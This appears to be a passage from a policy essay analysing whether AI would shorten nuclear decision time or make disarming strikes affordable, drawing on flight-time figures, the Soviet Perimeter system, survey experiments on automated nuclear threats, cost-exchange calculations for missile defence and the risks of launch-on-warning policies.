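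An attacker can also leave the other side less time by firing from closer. The table gives the usual figure for an intercontinental missile, Gronlund and Wright's calculations for a submarine missile, and estimates for India and Pakistan from the simple formula for short flights. The formula leaves out air resistance and the time the rocket spends accelerating, so real flights between the two capitals would take somewhat longer.

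| Flight | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | about 10,000 km | about 30 minutes |
| Submarine missile, efficient trajectory | 1,850 km | 12.5 minutes |
| Submarine missile, depressed trajectory | 1,850 km | about 7 minutes |
| Islamabad to New Delhi, efficient trajectory | about 690 km | about 6 minutes |
| Islamabad to New Delhi, starting at 20 degrees | about 690 km | about 4 minutes |

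Leaders in New Delhi or Islamabad would have the least time to decide, but with anything like American procedures, they could not launch on warning even if AI let them decide instantly. Blair's timeline allows four minutes for a first assessment, about two to write and send the order, two for the crews to act on it and five for the missiles to leave. That comes to 13 minutes, twice the flight time, not counting the time needed to reach the prime minister. If either state kept its warheads apart from its missiles, preparation would take longer.

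The human decision becomes the main limit on speed only if everything else is already very fast. Suppose a state whose neighbour's missiles could reach it in six minutes kept its own missiles ready to fire and had automatic links that took four minutes from detection to launch. Its leaders would have two minutes to decide. The councils that decide in India and Pakistan are unlikely to meet, hear the evidence and agree in that time. Such a state could let software decide, let field commanders decide, or give up launching before impact. Only the last option would reliably let it find out whether the warning was true before anyone acted on it.

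The attacker's decision time matters more in an attack on the leadership. Like a missile on a truck, a leader can leave before the weapon arrives. Suppose an attacker learns that a leader will be in a certain building for the next 20 minutes. A missile with a 30-minute flight would arrive too late. A missile with a seven-minute flight would arrive in time if the attacker decided and launched within 13 minutes, so cutting D from 20 minutes to ten would turn a miss into a hit.

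A president under attack would benefit more from faster warning than from faster advice. A missile with a seven-minute flight time could land before staff had reached the president. If software moved the first warning report from minute 4 to minute 2, bodyguards who acted at once would have five minutes to move the president instead of three.

The Arms Control Association reports that the first stage of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, is due by 2028 and will combine existing defences against attacks on leadership and attacks by smaller nuclear states. Those defences would have much less time to fire at a missile from a nearby submarine than at one from another continent.

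### Should a machine be able to retaliate?

If an attack might kill the leaders before they can respond, a state could arrange for a machine to respond for them. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, proposed that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system" based on AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarise the case, which runs roughly as follows:

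1. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear underwater drones leave the United States much less time to respond to a first strike.
2. Such a strike could therefore cripple American NC3 before anyone ordered retaliation.
3. An enemy who expected this would be less afraid to strike.
4. An automatic system would make retaliation more certain and so restore deterrence.

The claim about warning time is partly right, because sensors may detect gliders late and may miss stealthy cruise missiles entirely. An underwater drone is far slower than a missile and shortens the warning only if nobody notices it coming. But an automatic system could not react to the stealthiest of these weapons until they exploded, and by then it would not matter whether it took a second or an hour.

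It is much harder to judge whether a strike could prevent an American order, because little about the command links is public. An attacker would have similar doubts. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch in various circumstances. An attacker who killed the president could not be sure that nobody else was able to give the order.

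Critics of Lowther and McGiffin usually reply that missile submarines make an automated system unnecessary, because they can retaliate long after an attack. This is a strong reply to the argument that leaders would have too little time to decide, but a less complete one to the argument that command could be lost, because a surviving submarine still needs a valid order from someone with authority and a way to receive it.

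But a state can solve that problem without a machine that decides. Britain's prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Winnefeld's delayed response would also let a president's order outlast the president. Governments can also name more successors, spread them out and build tougher radio links. All of these keep a human decision in the process, and none of them has to be fast. Lowther and McGiffin's conclusion holds only if such measures would fail where an automatic system would work, which is doubtful because the automatic system would depend on sensors and links that the same attack might destroy.

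### What the Soviet system did

The best-known precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, officials first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

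On this account a human still made the last decision, so it is misleading to cite Perimeter as proof that a state has already handed nuclear launch to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous in the body of their paper but present it as an automated launch system in the abstract. It is unclear from public information how much of the system Russia still uses and whether Russia has automated more of it since.

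Perimeter's purpose is also open to interpretation. Soviet leaders kept it secret, so it was a poor deterrent. It may have been more useful for reassuring the leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could have switched the system on and waited, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leadership died. Used this way, Perimeter would have given leaders more time to decide, much as Winnefeld's delayed order would.

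VRYAN, a less famous Soviet program, is a better warning about using computers to judge an enemy's intentions. It was supposed to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to a 1990 American intelligence review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Faster computers would have produced the same wrong results sooner, because the problem was the data.

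### Automation as a threat

Apart from retaliation, a state might want to remove people from the launch decision to make its nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automatic system could do this. A leader who threatens a state that can retaliate may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer programmed to carry out the threat would do so regardless. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

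Three survey experiments in Britain were set during a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of this threat, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack. The other version did not mention automation. Members of the public read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

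The table shows how the automatic threat compared with the same threat under human control:

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if defied | Willingness to defy Russia | Fear of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | lower | about 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
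| 117 MPs, 2024 | no significant difference | about 9 points lower | no significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first survey that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let people override it. The change made the two threats more alike, which may help explain why one effect weakened.

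The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy, and it is rather odd. They thought Russia was about equally likely to use nuclear weapons with automation (39.1 percent) as without it (38.5 percent), but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the nine-point drop in willingness represents only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

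The experiments also tested the threat under favourable conditions. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO of this, and verifying that human control was missing would probably be as hard as verifying that it existed. A government that suspected a hidden off switch would have less reason to give in.

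In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used these results to argue that the danger deserves serious attention. It said that Perimeter was a defensive system, but that a state could use a similar one to seize territory and then frighten other countries out of intervening. It also reported that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This fits the first survey but overstates the results of all three, because the MPs did not find the automatic threat more credible.

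Their broader worry still seems reasonable. A leader who thinks automation might work as a threat could build it on weak evidence. However, the history of nuclear threats is a reason for caution. Scholars who doubt that such threats work often cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India did not. In the first British survey, explicit nuclear threats of either kind also increased support for military spending compared with the vaguer warning.

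If the threat works, it is because nobody can stop the machine, so this use of AI has almost nothing to do with speed. A system that launched a day after NATO's attack could be just as frightening if Putin could not cancel the launch in the meantime. Comparing decision time with flight time is therefore little help in judging whether a state might want to automate a threat.

### When faster fighting reaches nuclear forces

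A nuclear war may begin after days of conventional fighting and cyberattacks, and missile flight times do nothing to slow those down. Someone who accepts that a nuclear exchange cannot run at machine speed can still worry that a faster conflict will start one. The danger could develop in four steps:

1. Automated systems attack networks, radars or missile launchers faster than people can review each action.
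2. One of these attacks damages something that nuclear forces also depend on, such as a satellite link that carries both ordinary messages and launch orders.
3. The other side notices the damage and suspects that it is the start of a disarming strike.
4. Its leaders put their forces on alert, spread out their missiles or fire before they lose them.

AI would make the first two steps more frequent. Suppose one cyber intrusion in 10,000 reaches a network that nuclear forces use. Human teams making ten intrusions a day would cause such an incident about once every three years, while automated systems making 1,000 a day would cause one about every ten days. Each incident might be no more dangerous than before, but leaders would have to interpret many more of them correctly, perhaps several in the same crisis.

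The later steps still depend on people and need not be fast, because no missile is in the air and due to land in 30 minutes. Leaders could ask the other side for an explanation, perhaps through the planned US-China channel for AI-related incidents. But a leader who already expected a first strike might not believe the answer. If the intrusion had also disabled warning sensors, the leader might fear an unseen attack, since missile flight time gives leaders time to decide only if they can see the missiles coming.

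The evidence for this chain is uneven. Financial markets are the standard example of machines reacting to one another too quickly for people to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading cut share values by about $1 trillion within minutes, and the market later recovered. The crash makes the first step believable, but traders had connected those machines through a shared market. Military systems on opposing sides have no such market, and may interact less often or less predictably.

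Wargames offer some evidence of how people react. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran crisis games with military officers, officials and academics for a 2023 study that Schwartz and Horowitz summarise. Many players who could hack the enemy's NC3 chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this capability launched a nuclear attack. This is worrying, but these players attacked nuclear command on purpose, so the games do not show how leaders would respond to an accidental intrusion.

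Human checks in conventional war already show signs of strain. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Software searching for conventional missile launchers might also pick out nuclear ones that look much the same, and an officer approving dozens of targets an hour might not notice. No mistaken strike of this kind has been shown to have brought two states close to nuclear war, so the link to nuclear escalation is still an inference.

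A third party could also start the process deliberately. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI will make it easier for a state or an armed group to provoke two nuclear powers into fighting, by attacking their warning systems or spreading false information. Johnson thinks attacking warning systems is probably beyond less capable groups today, but expects AI and autonomy to make it easier. The argument is mostly theoretical, though it starts from a real case. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

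Israel's defence ministry declared the report false, and nothing worse happened. The story did not depend on AI and the minister was under no deadline, so the case is better evidence for Johnson's point about false information than for a fear of machine speed. The two countries were also not at war. Many convincing forgeries during a war would be much harder to correct, especially if a cyberattack had cut off the officials who could deny them.

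## Could AI-assisted research shorten delivery or make speed unnecessary?

The calculations so far cover only what faster software would add to a given set of weapons. AI could matter more by changing what a state can afford to build. With enough sensors and interceptors, a state might disarm an enemy even if its own missiles still took half an hour to arrive.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this could become realistic by the mid-2030s. The argument has four steps:

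1. A state that wants to disarm an enemy must meet six requirements at the same time.
2. Cost has kept states from meeting them, more than physics has.
3. AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware, which would cut its cost about tenfold.
4. A state with a large lead in AI would enjoy these savings while its enemy would not, so the enemy could not afford to keep up.

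The table lists the six requirements, how Pimpale thinks an attacker could meet each one, and how that would affect the time budget.

| Requirement | Pimpale's answer | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine missiles on depressed trajectories | Shortens delivery time, F |
| | Cyberattacks that delay or cast doubt on warnings | Lengthens the enemy's reaction time, R |
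| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | None on F |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | None on F |
| Destroy all silos | More accurate missiles | None directly |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Makes speed less important |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Smaller warheads that kill fewer civilians | None |

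### Which parts would shorten delivery?

Only the submarine missiles would reduce F, and they need little help from AI. In a longer essay on counterforce strikes, Pimpale says this approach depends least on AI because the submarines and missiles already exist.

Warheads on depressed trajectories arrive sooner but are too inaccurate to destroy silos, and research could change that. Pimpale expects better guidance to reduce the average error of future missiles to a few metres. If engineers achieved that on a depressed trajectory, an attacker could hit some silos in about 10 minutes instead of 30. This seems the most likely way for AI-assisted research to shorten delivery, but Pimpale does not show that such accuracy is possible on such a flat path.

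The attacker would still have to fire from close by. Pimpale estimates that eight or nine American missile submarines are normally at sea, and acknowledges that moving more of them towards an enemy's coast raises the chance of discovery. An enemy that noticed would probably send its own submarines out of port and its mobile launchers out of garrison. Better engineering also wouldn't shorten the distance from the sea to inland silos.

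Delaying the enemy's launch could work as well as delivering weapons sooner. On Blair's timeline, the last American silo missiles leave at most three minutes before the first warhead lands, so even a short delay could stop some of them from launching in time. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but points to the software flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that AI could help to confuse one. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, argues that AI would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. Attackers have crossed air gaps before, as with the Stuxnet virus, but an attacker who needs a delay of several minutes at exactly the right moment needs a reliable method, and cannot rehearse it on the enemy's real network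 without risking discovery.

Interceptors could make up for slow delivery. In the earlier example of an enemy that fires its missiles over two hours, 37.5 percent of the missiles escape if the attacker takes 15 minutes to decide, and 25 percent escape if it decides instantly. Interceptors that stopped nine in ten of the escaping missiles would reduce the share that gets through from 37.5 percent to less than 4 percent, with no change in D or F. Pimpale's case therefore depends more on whether an attacker could afford such interceptors than on how many minutes it could save.

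### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side has to spend to cancel $1 of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender spends $10 for each $1 its enemy spends, so the enemy can defeat the system by building more missiles. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only 10 cents for each $1 its enemy spends.

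That is a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale's general forecast is a tenfold fall, which would leave the interceptor and the missile at the same price.

Pimpale's evidence on costs supports an even smaller fall. It comes from the accounts of two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and building and launching rockets the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall a hundredfold, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 97 or 98 percent.

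The next table applies these figures to Pimpale's $1 million missile. The fifth row assumes a missile with 16 warheads, as in one of Pimpale's salvos, and four shots at each warhead. Pimpale gives current American ground-based interceptors a 55 percent chance of success, so four shots would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. The last row uses the American Physical Society's figure of 16,000 orbiting interceptors against ten Hwasong-18s.

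| Case | Price of one interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Spending to cancel $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | $10 million | 1 | $10 |
| Free research and administration | $3.1 million to $5.1 million | 1 | $3.10 to $5.10 |
| Tenfold fall | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Hundredfold fall | $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Hundredfold fall, 16 warheads | $100,000 | 64 | $6.40 |
| Hundredfold fall, interceptors in orbit | $100,000 | 1,600 | $160 |

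The last two rows are somewhat unfair to Pimpale. A missile with 16 warheads would cost more than a missile with one, and the interceptors are supposed to stop only missiles that survive a first strike. If that strike destroyed 95 percent of the enemy's missiles, the enemy would have to buy 20 for each one that survived. The ratio for interceptors in orbit would then improve from $160 to $8, which still favours the enemy.

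### Could costs fall further?

Pimpale has a reasonable answer to the accounting objection. Production costs also include intellectual labour, such as the work of quality and test engineers, and the prices of purchased parts include their makers' research. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also have high documentation and security clearance costs, which AI could reduce. These savings could take the total well beyond threefold.

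Some costs would hardly change, however. In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that an existing American ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million and expects AI to bring this down to $3 million. Each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. The combined cost would therefore fall from about $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors together to share construction costs.

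The longer essay estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost $20 billion, half to build and half to launch, which is small compared with an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year. The estimate assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100, which depends more on reusable rockets than on AI. At $1,600, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion, and making them cheaper to build would save relatively little.

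Other estimates are far higher. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an American Enterprise Institute scenario in which up to 85,400 orbiting interceptors could cost $6 trillion, or about $70 million each, compared with Pimpale's $200,000. Part of the gap may be upkeep, since Pimpale prices only building and launching the interceptors once. Even the official estimates for Golden Dome as a whole range from the Pentagon's $185 billion to the Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). However, analysts expect interceptors to drive the programme's costs more than launches, as Albon reported in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). This helps Pimpale's case because better engineering would then address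 the largest expense.

The fourth step of the argument, that the enemy's costs stay the same, is weaker than the third. If AI also cut the price of the enemy's missile from $1 million to $100,000, a $100,000 interceptor would have no cost advantage. Pimpale's longer essay estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, much less time than it would take to build any of these systems. Russia is more exposed because it has no comparable AI industry. Similarly, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, considers an American lead probably insufficient to overcome China's deterrent, but expects states without their own AI to lose ground eventually.

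### Building and testing take time

Faster design can save at most the time that design takes. Pimpale's longer essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a weapon takes four years to design and four to test and produce, AI that designed it instantly would still leave four years of testing and production.

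Pimpale allows three to five years to build a missile defence against a weakened enemy, and regards mass production as the main technical uncertainty. Factories depend on practical knowledge that AI may have trouble learning because workers have never written it down. Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit in five years would mean building and launching about 55 a day, or about 55 tonnes a day at Pimpale's assumed weight of one tonne each.

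The enemy would see this happening and could respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that the response might be slow, because major weapons take a long time to replace. It gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipyards began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. A state with five years' notice could not rely on a new submarine of that kind.

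It could use cheaper measures, though. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace list several that need no advanced technology. A state can hang nets over roads, build decoy launchers, drive its launchers faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It could also deliver a weapon without using a missile, so that interceptors in orbit would not stop it. Pimpale thinks an attacker with better AI would overcome each new countermeasure faster than the enemy could invent the next. That may be true of complicated devices, but it is less plausible for nets and decoys, because a state can add hundreds of them without inventing anything.

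Winter-Levy points out that an enemy might not notice if a state used AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects, since this would not require launching a satellite or building a factory. If this suddenly made launchers easier to find, the enemy might leave them exposed for months or years. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines before the Soviet Union adapted, though never good enough to disarm it. Better analysis would not, however, provide the interceptors that Pimpale's attacker needs to stop the weapons it missed.

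### Would a nearly perfect attack be enough?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly argue that an attacker has to succeed against all of an opponent's nuclear forces at once. A single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. They cite work by Tom Stefanick, who expects such submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so an American president who heard that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to take that on trust.

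The podcast's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), considers a first strike that is 95 percent effective. Such a strike would leave China with 30 of its roughly 600 warheads, three times the ten that Glaser and Fetter thought might bring down the American economy. Some of the 30 might be unable to reach the United States, but an attacker could hardly count on that.

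Pimpale would reply that interceptors can deal with the remainder. If each of 30 warheads had an independent 90 percent chance of being stopped, three would get through on average, and there would be only a 4 percent chance that none did. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require about a 99.65 percent chance of stopping each warhead. An unexpected decoy, or anything else that could make many interceptors fail at once, would make that even harder to guarantee.

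How sure would a leader have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a simple formula. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, V is the gain if it does, D is the damage if it fails (not decision time, as elsewhere), and I is the fixed cost of trying. If waiting is safe, a strike is worthwhile only when

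V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the damage from failure is 100 and the fixed cost is negligible. With a 50 percent chance of success, the gain would have to exceed 100 to justify the attempt. The threshold falls to about 11 with a 90 percent chance and about 1 with a 99 percent chance. So a leader does not strictly need the certainty that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, but a one-in-ten chance of losing dozens of cities would be far too great a risk for most political goals.

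The result changes if waiting is dangerous. A leader might see a 10 percent chance that the enemy will strike first and do as much damage as would follow a failed first strike by the leader's own side. Waiting would then have the same expected loss as a first strike with a 90 percent chance of success, so the leader would have no reason to prefer waiting, even if success brought no gain. A capability that no leader would use in peacetime could therefore become tempting in a severe crisis.

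Winter-Levy also acknowledges that "damage limitation" has long been American policy. By that standard, an attack that left three warheads instead of 600 would have achieved a lot. The case against Pimpale is therefore much stronger for a calculated attack in peacetime than for a desperate one during a war.

### How much would far more capable AI change?

Two essays address the same question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Lawfare, 2025), Goldstein and Salib suggest that nuclear weapons might resist AGI partly because they are so simple. The first bombs contained no computers, and a missile can fly with 1950s electronics. Attackers cannot hack a warhead that has no network connection, although they might hack the systems that carry launch orders. Goldstein and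 Salib are unsure whether deterrence would survive, but they warn against assuming that AI has no limits.

Weisiger is more confident that it would survive. War is competitive, so opponents make themselves unpredictable, and even a perfect intelligence would have to gamble. Acting faster also has limits, because armies soon find ways to counter a new weapon and factories can replace losses only so quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets.

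Weisiger argues that rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Pimpale would probably accept this logic but deny that these conditions will last. Weisiger gives good reasons to expect countermeasures, but does not examine whether cheap satellites and interceptors could reverse either condition.

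Goldstein and Salib add that AI could make a state much more powerful without affecting nuclear deterrence. Nuclear threats are believable mainly when a state's own survival is at stake, so a state with much better AI might win wars fought through allies or over distant territory, even without faster missiles or a way to find enemy submarines.

### What fear of a disarming strike could do first

A state can react to an enemy's new weapons before they are built. One reader of Pimpale's essay commented that states would rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believed a disarming strike might one day be possible. Pimpale agrees that projects to develop this capability would affect policy before they were finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the "mere impression" that an enemy can locate a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. Horowitz treats beliefs about AI progress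 as a separate influence on the nuclear risks that states take.

The danger comes partly from the fact that a state can change its launch policy much faster than it can build new forces. A new class of submarine can take a decade and more silos can take years, but a policy can change in a day. A state that plans to ride out an attack before responding gives its leaders hours to decide. If it begins to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive, it can switch to launch on warning, which leaves them only minutes. Its rival then has to worry that a false alarm could bring a real attack, and may put its own forces on higher alert. Both sides end up with less time to decide, even though missile flight times haven't changed.

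As a rough calculation, suppose each of two states has one serious false alarm every ten years, and that launch on warning creates a 1 percent chance that such an alarm leads to a mistaken launch. If both states adopted launch on warning for ten years while each waited for the other's new weapons, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 2 percent, even if the weapons never worked.

States worried about AI attacks on their command systems might also want fewer steps between an attack and a response, according to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which presents an analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might give launch authority to more people, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) predicts that automated launch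 will appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. It says that handing decisions to AI might make them more rational, but a state that automated out of fear would probably have little time to check whether its decisions were more rational.

So far, there is little evidence that AI itself is causing such changes. China began moving towards launch on warning while it was also expanding its silos and building better sensors, and its researchers' worries about American AI are only one possible reason for the move. According to Pimpale's longer essay, Russia announced a policy in 2024 that allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air or space attack has been launched and is crossing its border. That policy also has many possible causes. The historical evidence is better for missile defence, since Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union expanded its warhead stockpile in response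 to American missile defence plans.

A state that feared falling behind in AI might attack its rival's data centres. In the longer essay, Pimpale writes that warning systems cannot tell whether an incoming ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead, and that many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. A conventional strike on them could look like an attempt to kill the president, who would have minutes to judge whether it was. Pimpale recommends building important data centres far from targets like Washington.

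Pimpale doubts that a treaty could prevent all this, because the leading state would have no incentive to limit its own satellites, interceptors or AI. But it would have one incentive, which is to keep the weaker state from adopting launch on warning. Under that policy, a false alarm could lead the weaker state to fire at the leading state, and the weaker state would have to recognise the mistake without the leading state's better AI.
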